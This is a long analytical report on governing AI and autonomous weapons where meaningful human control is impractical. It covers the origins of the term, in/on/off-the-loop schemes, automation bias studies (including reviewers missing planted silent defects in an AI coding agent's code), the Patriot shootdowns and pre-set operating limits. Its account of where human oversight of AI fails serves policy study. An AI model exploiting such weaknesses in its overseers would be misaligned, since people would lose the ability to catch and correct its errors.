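# Governing AI Where Meaningful Human Control Is Not Possible

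## What is meaningful human control, and where is it impossible?

Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough informed and effective control over an automated system to remain responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to driverless cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. Its exact meaning is still disputed.

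The demand for meaningful human control assumes a person who can see what a machine is about to do, understand it, and stop or change it. Many rules for artificial intelligence rely on such a person, but for some machines nobody can fill that role. A warship's missile defence may have only seconds to respond to an attack. Trading software places orders faster than anyone can read them, and a driverless car has to brake before a remote supervisor could react. For systems like these, governments and companies use substitutes, such as limits set in advance, testing, certification, automatic cut-offs, audits, approval by institutions and liability for harm. How well a substitute works depends on what the person was there to do, and there are several accounts of that role in the literature.

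### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Its Ministry of Defence, in a doctrine note of 2011, had meanwhile described a drone that reports targets to a supervisor and called it "only a small technical step" to a drone that fires on the strength of its own sensors. The ministry thought such an attack could be entirely legal. Article 36 wanted to know what the promised control amounted to, and proposed three requirements for every individual attack:

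- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons for choosing each target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human being takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, the organisation noted, and it held that this alone was "clearly not sufficient".

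The idea reached the United Nations in May 2014, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first discussed autonomous weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, offered the parties a much stricter standard, under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack.

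Horowitz and Scharre (2015) objected in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that hardly any weapon in history would pass that test. Armies have fought without a live view of the target since the catapult, and a rock cannot be recalled once thrown. Horowitz and Scharre started instead from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and asked what the human role in them has in common. They found three elements. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. And the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. These elements exclude a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, because that person makes no judgment about any of the shots.

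Most existing practice will meet a standard derived from it, including the use of "fire and forget" missiles that nobody can redirect after launch. Horowitz and Scharre accept this openly. A trained operator knows how such a missile behaves and where its limits lie, and they count that as control. Their definition is therefore little help to anyone who suspects that some current weapons are already too loosely controlled.

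Diplomats have since adopted other terms. The treaty expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats this phrase and "meaningful human control" as interchangeable. The United States dislikes the word "control". It holds that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context and that computers may perform some functions better than people, as legal scholar Masoud Zamani recounts in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

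The expert group's final report of September 2026 affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But the report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Two months later, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. It left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

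### In, on and off the loop

Engineers often describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. Britain's Reaper drones worked this way in 2012, when the government told Parliament that every use of their weapons depended on a command from the flight crew.

A person *on the loop* can override actions but does not have to approve them. By 2015, Horowitz and Scharre had counted at least 30 countries with defences of this type, which protect ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, but they do not approve each target.

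A person *off the loop* can do neither once the system is running. An example is a munition that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be called back. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what, when or where it will strike.

The legal literature has a near match for these positions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) adopts three terms from the scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini: "denied autonomy" (a human controls all critical events), "supervised autonomy" (humans monitor throughout and intervene when necessary) and "boxed autonomy" (a human confines the system to an operational box). The last term differs from "off the loop", which means only that nobody can step in afterwards, whether or not anyone confined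 the system beforehand. Carmakers have their own scale, from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle has full operational control and people at most monitor it from a distance.

All these schemes classify control by the person's position relative to the loop, but they are little guide to how good the control is. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, and an operator with two seconds to veto a launch is on the loop. Whether such people make any difference is an empirical question that can't be settled by their position alone.

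### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most developed attempt to say what makes control meaningful. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help somebody in danger does not meet the first condition, because the phobia overrides reasons he accepts. A victim of brainwashing does not meet the second. The paper extends both conditions from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

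Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use *tracking* for the condition that a system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. A system meets the condition if it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, had those facts or reasons been different. Good results alone don't establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that hit only lawful targets in trials could have the same defect if it was responding to some other feature of the test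 range that happened to coincide with lawful targets.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. The condition is modeled on the drunk driver, who has lost control by the time of the crash but is responsible for it because of an earlier choice to drink.

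The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly how limited it is but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, because they lack training, overestimate what the weapon can do. No one satisfies the tracing condition, even though no one has acted maliciously. The result is a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but no one fairly can.

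Meaningful human control, on this account, does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack for exactly that reason, meets both conditions. The reasons a system tracks can also be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator, so a system might be under meaningful human control while nobody is watching it.

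The word "relevant" is the weak point in practice, because whose reasons count, and how responsive the system must be to them, depend on the setting. The paper acknowledges that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

### Does an earlier decision count as control?

The legal scholar Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks existing NATO targeting procedures can be enough for meaningful human control. Roorda argues that commanders who follow these procedures properly will send an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that they are directly to blame if they send it anywhere else. Asaro and O'Connell disagree and insist on a human decision close in time to each attack.

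Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to its effects in time or space, but they doubt that current procedures achieve such control. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, of what a general would have to weigh before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, how well its software resists tampering, whether staff can deactivate it at once, and how the people who monitor it are trained. A commander can complete the whole procedure without understanding much of this.

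Roff and Moyes (2016) take a stricter view in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The laws of war place duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", from which they infer that humans must exercise judgment over each attack. In their view, orders from higher levels of command, whether operational or strategic, do not count as control over attacks, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

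They worry that if the word "attack" can cover a week of strikes across a province, one decision at the start of the week will satisfy almost any rule. The argument is good, but it depends on a limit to how far apart in space and time the targets of one attack may lie, and they admit that nobody has set one. They also allow that for systems faster than people, the "timely intervention" they call for may come from a process or another system. This is a large concession, since it lets an automatic cut-off replace part of what a person does.

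Some of the disagreement is about what people are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, and that others soon dropped those words. It then became unclear whether people were meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or the attack. States still take advantage of this ambiguity. In September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey said for the record that references to control in the expert group's text do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

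### Five purposes of control

Another part of the disagreement goes away once people say what they want control for. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that calls for meaningful human control usually don't specify its purpose, and she distinguishes five.

*Safety* is the most familiar reason for human control. A person is there to catch mistakes, so that person belongs wherever they prevent the most harm, and we can only find out where that is by measuring. If the machine does better alone, safety is no reason to keep anyone at the controls.

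*Responsibility* requires somebody to answer for the outcome. This purpose leaves more freedom about where in the process that person sits. One could assign responsibility to developers, to the officials who bought the system or to those who chose to deploy it, as long as the assignment is clear. Davidovic distinguishes this from accountability in a narrow sense, which is knowing why a decision came out one way and not another. Software that explains outputs can sometimes provide that knowledge, but it cannot be held responsible for the outcome.

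Some people think that a machine violates a person's *dignity* by killing them, however accurately it selects its targets. On most versions of this view, a human must take the final step that leads to a death. Improving the sensors or running longer trials does not answer this objection. Similar worries arise outside war, for instance over end-of-life decisions in hospitals.

*Democratic engagement and consent* concern the people affected by an AI system rather than its operator. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score may want to understand the scoring well enough to contest it, and would still have that interest if the score were perfectly accurate.

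*Institutional stability* differs from the other purposes. Sometimes a visible human presence maintains public trust even though it makes no measurable difference to safety, as a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle might. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to have a human there. This purpose is the most open to abuse, because the mere appearance of control can satisfy it.

A measure can serve one of these purposes and not another. Careful planning before an attack may serve responsibility very well but do nothing for dignity, which partly explains why Roorda and Asaro reach opposite conclusions about the same procedure. Any substitute for the human controller will also serve some purposes better than others. A certificate or a cut-off switch might make a system safer but leave the people it affects with no way to object, so one has to assess each substitute against each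 purpose separately.

People disagree about what "control" means, so this report uses a narrower term, *direct control*, for a person's ability to understand and change a system's individual action while the system is operating and before the action takes effect. Someone who sets limits, starts the machine and walks away has no direct control, though the limits may or may not count as another kind of control.

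### What defeats direct control

Speed is the plainest obstacle, and a calculation shows how little time there can be. Take a ship whose radar stands 20 metres above the water, and a missile that approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is quite close. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, gives the greatest distance at which the radar can detect it:

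$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})$$

Here *d* is in kilometres and the two heights are in metres. For heights of 20 and 5 metres, *d* is about 28 kilometres. At 680 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 41 seconds. If 20 missiles arrive together and one officer has to consider each in turn, the officer has about 2 seconds for each.

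Even that overstates the time available, because the defending missile also needs time to fly. If it also averages 680 metres per second, and the captain wants the interception to happen at least 5 kilometres from the ship, the crew must fire within about 26 seconds of detection, which leaves 1.3 seconds per incoming missile. In that time an officer might press a button, but could hardly judge whether the radar track is really a missile and whether a civilian aircraft is nearby.

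The number of decisions is itself an obstacle to meaningful human control, even when none of them is urgent. Article 36 argued that control over weapons stops being meaningful when a system carries out many attacks that each need separate, timely consideration. The same problem arises in civilian software on a larger scale. If a platform decides on a million posts a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all would take about 8,300 hours a day, or just over a thousand people working eight-hour shifts.

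Control at a distance also depends on a working connection. Russia's Uran-9, a remotely operated combat vehicle, frequently lost its remote control function in Syria, as Zamani notes in his Lieber Institute article. An enemy can cause the same failure by jamming signals. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so distance alone prevents anyone on Earth from steering a rover around a rock it has just reached.

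Direct control also requires understanding the system, which complexity makes harder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely predict the behavior of systems that learn from data and keep learning in an open environment, and that even their programmers may be unable to explain a particular output. In one of their scenarios, a company uses software to score video interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but receives no explanation of the scores. Even if it spent a week on each applicant and could overrule the software every time, it would have no basis for deciding when to do so.

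The last obstacle is that sometimes a person could intervene but would make the result worse. Airliners carry systems that detect an impending collision and coordinate avoiding manoeuvres between the two aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the pilot can override these systems, but the default policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to them. A pilot who improvises may undo a manoeuvre that the other aircraft relies on. Direct control is possible here, but unwise if the aim is safety. Someone who values control for the sake of dignity could reasonably still want it, so this case should be kept separate from the others.

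### Impossible, or only slower and dearer?

People often call human control "impossible" when they mean that it would require giving up too much. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system could still do its job if it were slowed down enough for a person to understand and approve each action. The missile defence would fail because the attacker determines how quickly it must respond. The Mars rover could still do its job to some extent if it stopped at every rock to wait for instructions, though it would cover far less ground.

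The hiring software passes easily. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenario, staff used to do the first round of selection, and the employer bought the software to save time and money. The company may have good reasons not to hire the thousand reviewers for its content platform, but those reasons are also about cost, and can be weighed against what the reviewers would have achieved.

High-speed trading is a less clear case. A firm that profits from price differences lasting thousandths of a second cannot have a person approve each order. But the speed is part of the market's design, and whoever writes the exchange's rules could change it. If an exchange matched orders once a minute, a person could at least look at the larger ones.

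Even in the ship example, the limit of 2 seconds per missile came partly from the height of the radar mast. With the radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives a range of about 235 kilometres, or nearly six minutes of warning. That is 17 seconds for each of the 20 missiles, and longer if several officers divide the work. The formula covers only the geometry, though, and picking out a small object close to the waves at that range is much harder than the figure suggests. Keeping an aircraft overhead day and night is also very expensive. The officer on watch can do nothing about the short warning when the missiles appear, but it resulted partly from a choice made years earlier by the people who planned and equipped the fleet.

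Competition narrows such choices. Horowitz and Scharre warn that armed forces may accept less human control over their weapons to keep pace with rivals. If one side builds a faster missile, the other has a reason to automate its defences. Each side can then truthfully say that it had no time to keep people in the decision, even though neither may have wanted to remove them. Anyone who claims that direct control is infeasible therefore needs to specify for whom, at what point, and given which earlier purchases.

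## Does a human overseer help if they cannot really control the system?

When people cannot directly control an AI system, the easiest response is to have someone approve its output or watch over it anyway. Governments have written this into many rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents that tell public bodies how people should oversee their algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for children who may be suffering neglect. Green found the documents through news stories, academic articles and searches for recent legislation, and picked the risk scores because they were controversial, so the sample is not random.

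Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes on its own, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they describe a reviewer who has the authority to overrule the system, understands how it works, and considers all other relevant factors in the case.

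Green thinks people can't reliably oversee algorithms. A ban on purely automated decisions is easy to get round because, read literally, it allows an official to sign whatever the computer produces. Giving officials real discretion helps little more, because people tend to use it badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice, but typically to detain people it recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations doesn't help much either, and in some experiments it led people to trust wrong ones more.

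Green also points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do. They then ask the same staff to judge whether its predictions are good, which is harder than making predictions.

Some of this evidence is open to dispute, because a judge who detains a defendant with a low score may be weighing something the score omits. Green acknowledges that pretrial scores leave out factors that judges have to consider. Omitted factors are a weaker excuse for treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently. If judges oversee algorithms poorly with hours to spare, there is little reason to expect better from a missile battery crew that has only seconds.

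Green's second charge is that oversight rules make faulty tools look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, and there is no point in using one that may only accompany decisions a judge would have reached anyway.

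I would make the charge a little narrower than he does, because the record doesn't allow certainty about motives. Courts and agencies plainly cite human discretion when they defend these tools, but nobody knows how many would have given the tools up without it.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It causes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they follow its incorrect advice. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

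*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review the work of an AI coding agent. Thirty-six participants each completed six programming tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

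Skill and feedback both made a difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, so alertness may fade quickly, although these numbers are small.

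Catching 39% of defects is poor for a safeguard, though without a reviewer all 71 would have gone through. The participants also had no time limit. Those who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and reviewers of a fast system don't have that extra time.

Better displays have so far helped overseers less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which describes three studies of people checking the steps an agent had taken, found that a new interface spelling out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In a smaller study, *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some participants overlooked an agent's first mistake because it kept working and they expected it to correct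 itself. Review can also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that agents may hand control back only after they have begun or finished a consequential action.

Some people defer to machines more than others. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets' judgment was less distorted than that of comparable members of the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how officers behave under fire.

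The choice of participants also matters in other studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers paid for small jobs, who had no stake in the answers. All four studies without the bias asked experts to do tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much less. Some of the bias found in the laboratory may therefore come from participants' lack of interest.

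### When developers tune the operator

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, raises a different worry, which applies even to operators who are expert, attentive and unhurried. Armed forces test a weapon with its intended operators. When the combination performs badly, developers can change the display or the operators' training as well as the software, and they keep making changes until operators reliably accept the right answer.

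She imagines a system that identifies targets better than people do. In trials, the operators keep distrusting it when a target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the distracting information, and the operators then accept the system's identifications more often, and correctly. This improves results in the trials, but it also makes it easier for operators to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they exercised judgment.

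A calculation shows how little an approval can be worth. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, and the operator approves 99% of its correct choices and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that an approved choice is right is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.99}{0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.954$$

The operator's approval raises the probability that the system's choice is right from 95% to 95.4%. If the operator approved only 30% of the wrong choices, approval would raise it to 98.4%.

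If the trials resemble real use, a design that guides operators towards the right answer takes no more control from them than a clear altimeter takes from a pilot. But in the field the object beside the target might really be a school bus, and the developers have removed the cue that would have made the operator hesitate. A high rate of agreement in trials can't reveal this problem. Trials would have to include cases where the machine is wrong and count how often operators refuse.

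### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The crew checked electronically whether it was a friendly aircraft and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry's findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

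A minute is a long time compared with the 1.3 seconds per missile in the earlier example of the ship. The crew had very little to do with it, though:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace.
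- Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that could have marked the aircraft as friendly. The Tornado's own equipment for answering the other had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

Had they waited, the inquiry thought, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

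Eleven days later, more people were involved, but two batteries and a command centre all mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the command centre ordered the launch that killed the pilot, Nathan White. A second or third person adds little protection if they all rely on similar equipment and hear one another's conclusions before reaching their own.

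The inquiries did not recommend removing human operators. The British board made 12 recommendations, including researching why the Tornado's identification equipment failed and coordinating the use of airspace more closely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It judged that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the crews in Iraq had faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With those numbers, software that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

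Its advice makes sense when there is no heavy attack and the crew has time to use better information. It offers much less during a heavy attack, which is what the automatic mode was meant for. Relying more on human judgment can also lead to mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

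### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, in which ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for the design faced any known consequences. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Green notes that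 the same chief had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time.

The pattern isn't universal. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command disciplined no one over the F/A-18 either, although NBC's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated procedures. Sparing the crews seems right, but it leaves open who should have been held responsible for the three deaths.

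### The case for keeping a person

Reviewers do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. They were deciding which reports of neglect to investigate, so they could check the score against the report itself. The Patriot crew had no independent source to check against. Access to independent information may explain more of the difference between good and bad oversight than a formal veto does.

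The EU's AI Act takes some account of these problems. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission called human oversight and the Act's other safeguards "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to protect against the dangers that remain after a high-risk system has met the other requirements. Manufacturers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the article requires them to remain aware of automation bias.

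This is better than requiring a signature, and it puts part of the burden on the manufacturer. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, so a duty of awareness probably won't cure it. A stop button is also a limited remedy for a fast system, because it can prevent later actions but doesn't give anyone direct control over the first.

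The Act does not cover military systems, for which DiNapoli makes a separate case. He agrees that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls nothing, and he wants the US military to stop talking about "the loop". His test is whether "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape" what a system does. People can meet this test as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the whole system, and less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He disputes the claim that machines have become too fast for human control, arguing that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

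The analogy works better for a supervisor who can notice mistakes in time to correct them. In DiNapoli's example, a person overseeing a swarm of drones learns that some have acted against her intentions and corrects the rest. That could prevent a second wrongful strike but not the first. His claim that the roles can make up for one another is also doubtful in some cases. More testing before a war can't give the software the information that a particular aircraft's transmitter is broken on a given night, which a crew with a working radio link might find out.

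There is good reason to distrust a safeguard that consists only of a person with a veto, and to demand evidence that the person catches errors at the speed and volume of real use. But the alternatives may not be any better. Green's proposal that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before using it also needs evidence. The Patriot battery in Kuwait would have classified the Tornado as a missile even without its crew. People with far more than a minute to think had chosen its classification criteria, and the inquiry listed those criteria among the factors that contributed to the accident.

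## Can limits set before use replace control during use?

If the Patriot's classification criteria had covered only the missiles Iraq possessed, they might not have matched the descending Tornado. The aircraft could then have survived even if the Patriot crew had been no quicker or better informed.

*Operating limits* are restrictions that people fix before use on where, when, for how long and against what a system may act. They are an obvious substitute for a person who cannot keep up, because they move the decision to a time when somebody can think about it. A weapon's limits usually cover five things:

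- the area in which it may search and strike, which affects who and what can be nearby
- the duration, which affects how old its user's information can get
- the type of target, in terms that sensors can pick up, such as a radar signal or the sound and outline of a tank
- the number of times it may fire, which caps the damage from a mistake
- the conditions for aborting, such as losing track of its own position, after which it must hold fire, return or disable itself

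Some limits are physical. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and that one with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away. Other limits are settings or orders, which protect people only if the software works and the users follow the orders.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts control measures into three groups: controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment of use, and human supervision. When nobody can supervise the weapon, control has to come entirely from the first two.

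### Aegis and Harpy

Aegis, the American ship-defence system that the Vincennes carried, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Davidovic describes how commanders govern it by choosing "doctrines", which match types of control to types of threat. The system has four levels of autonomy, so a captain can let it respond to one kind of threat by itself and keep a person in the loop for another. A captain in mid-ocean with an enemy fleet nearby might let Aegis fire on its own at anything fast and low, but might want to approve every shot at anything high when the ship is in a strait under a busy airline route. Choosing a doctrine in advance means the captain doesn't have to decide about each missile, but this works only if the captain has guessed the threats correctly.

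The crew stays aboard, so the captain may be able to change a bad choice. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, depends much more on limits set before launch. Its users program an area, and the munition then flies over it, searches for radar emissions and attacks their source. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

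The Harpy targets only radars. A radar signal is good evidence of a radar, but it contains no information about who is near the antenna. The limits on area and time therefore have to protect anyone nearby, but an area that is empty at first may not stay empty for nine hours.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood argues that limits like these can amount to meaningful human control by themselves, even when nobody can reach the weapon after launch. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F (22°C) does not decide each time whether the heating should come on, but the thermostat still carries out that person's intention, and the temperature is still that person's doing. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks controlling the policy loop is enough if people understand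 the machine well enough to foresee what it will do. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field and assumes users act in good faith.

One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A user who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Each precaution rules out some possible mistakes, but each also depends on local knowledge, such as knowing that some farmers work through the night during the harvest.

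Wood distinguishes *will-extending* machines, which carry out what the user has decided, from *will-offloading* machines, which take over the user's judgment. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to an analyst who has come to trust it more than himself. On this view, a weapon that nobody can recall may be under better human control than a system in which a person approves every strike. That reverses the usual ranking of "in the loop" above "off the loop", and the evidence on automation bias gives Wood some support. But people can also offload their judgment before launch, as a commander does by accepting whatever search area the planning software suggests, however small the area is.

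The thermostat is an easy case because its mistakes are usually small and simple to correct. Wood imagines a harder one, in which a smart thermostat keeps its owner comfortable but the owner can adjust it only early in the morning. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Wood concludes that the owner had control and neglected a duty, perhaps out of forgetfulness.

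That seems right if the visit was scheduled. If the colleague arrived unannounced at noon, the owner had not forgotten anything and could not adjust the thermostat. The thermostat would still be extending the owner's will, but this would not help the colleague and would give little reason to blame the owner.

Wood accepts that control in his sense guarantees very little. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the weapon, he writes, and is using it with gross negligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand or predict to blind firing, but treats this as a *lack* of control over the weapon's effects. Both would condemn the shot. Wood's sense of control helps to identify who is to blame for it, but the people it could hit have more reason to care about the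 ICRC's sense, which concerns the weapon's effects.

### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more thorough way to decide beforehand, called an *advance control directive*. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. In an advance control directive, a commander gives similar instructions for a machine that will act when nobody can intervene.

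Planning starts in simulation. The commander works with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, who slow down fast systems such as cyber defences and speed up slow ones such as long-range underwater vehicles, so that people can follow and judge each decision. The commander then signs a document that covers, among other things:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain and weather it needs
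- the missions the directive authorises
- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- the records the machine must keep

Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic counter-cyber operations. She argues only that a weapon ought to have a directive if using it this way is justified, not that any particular weapon should be used this way.

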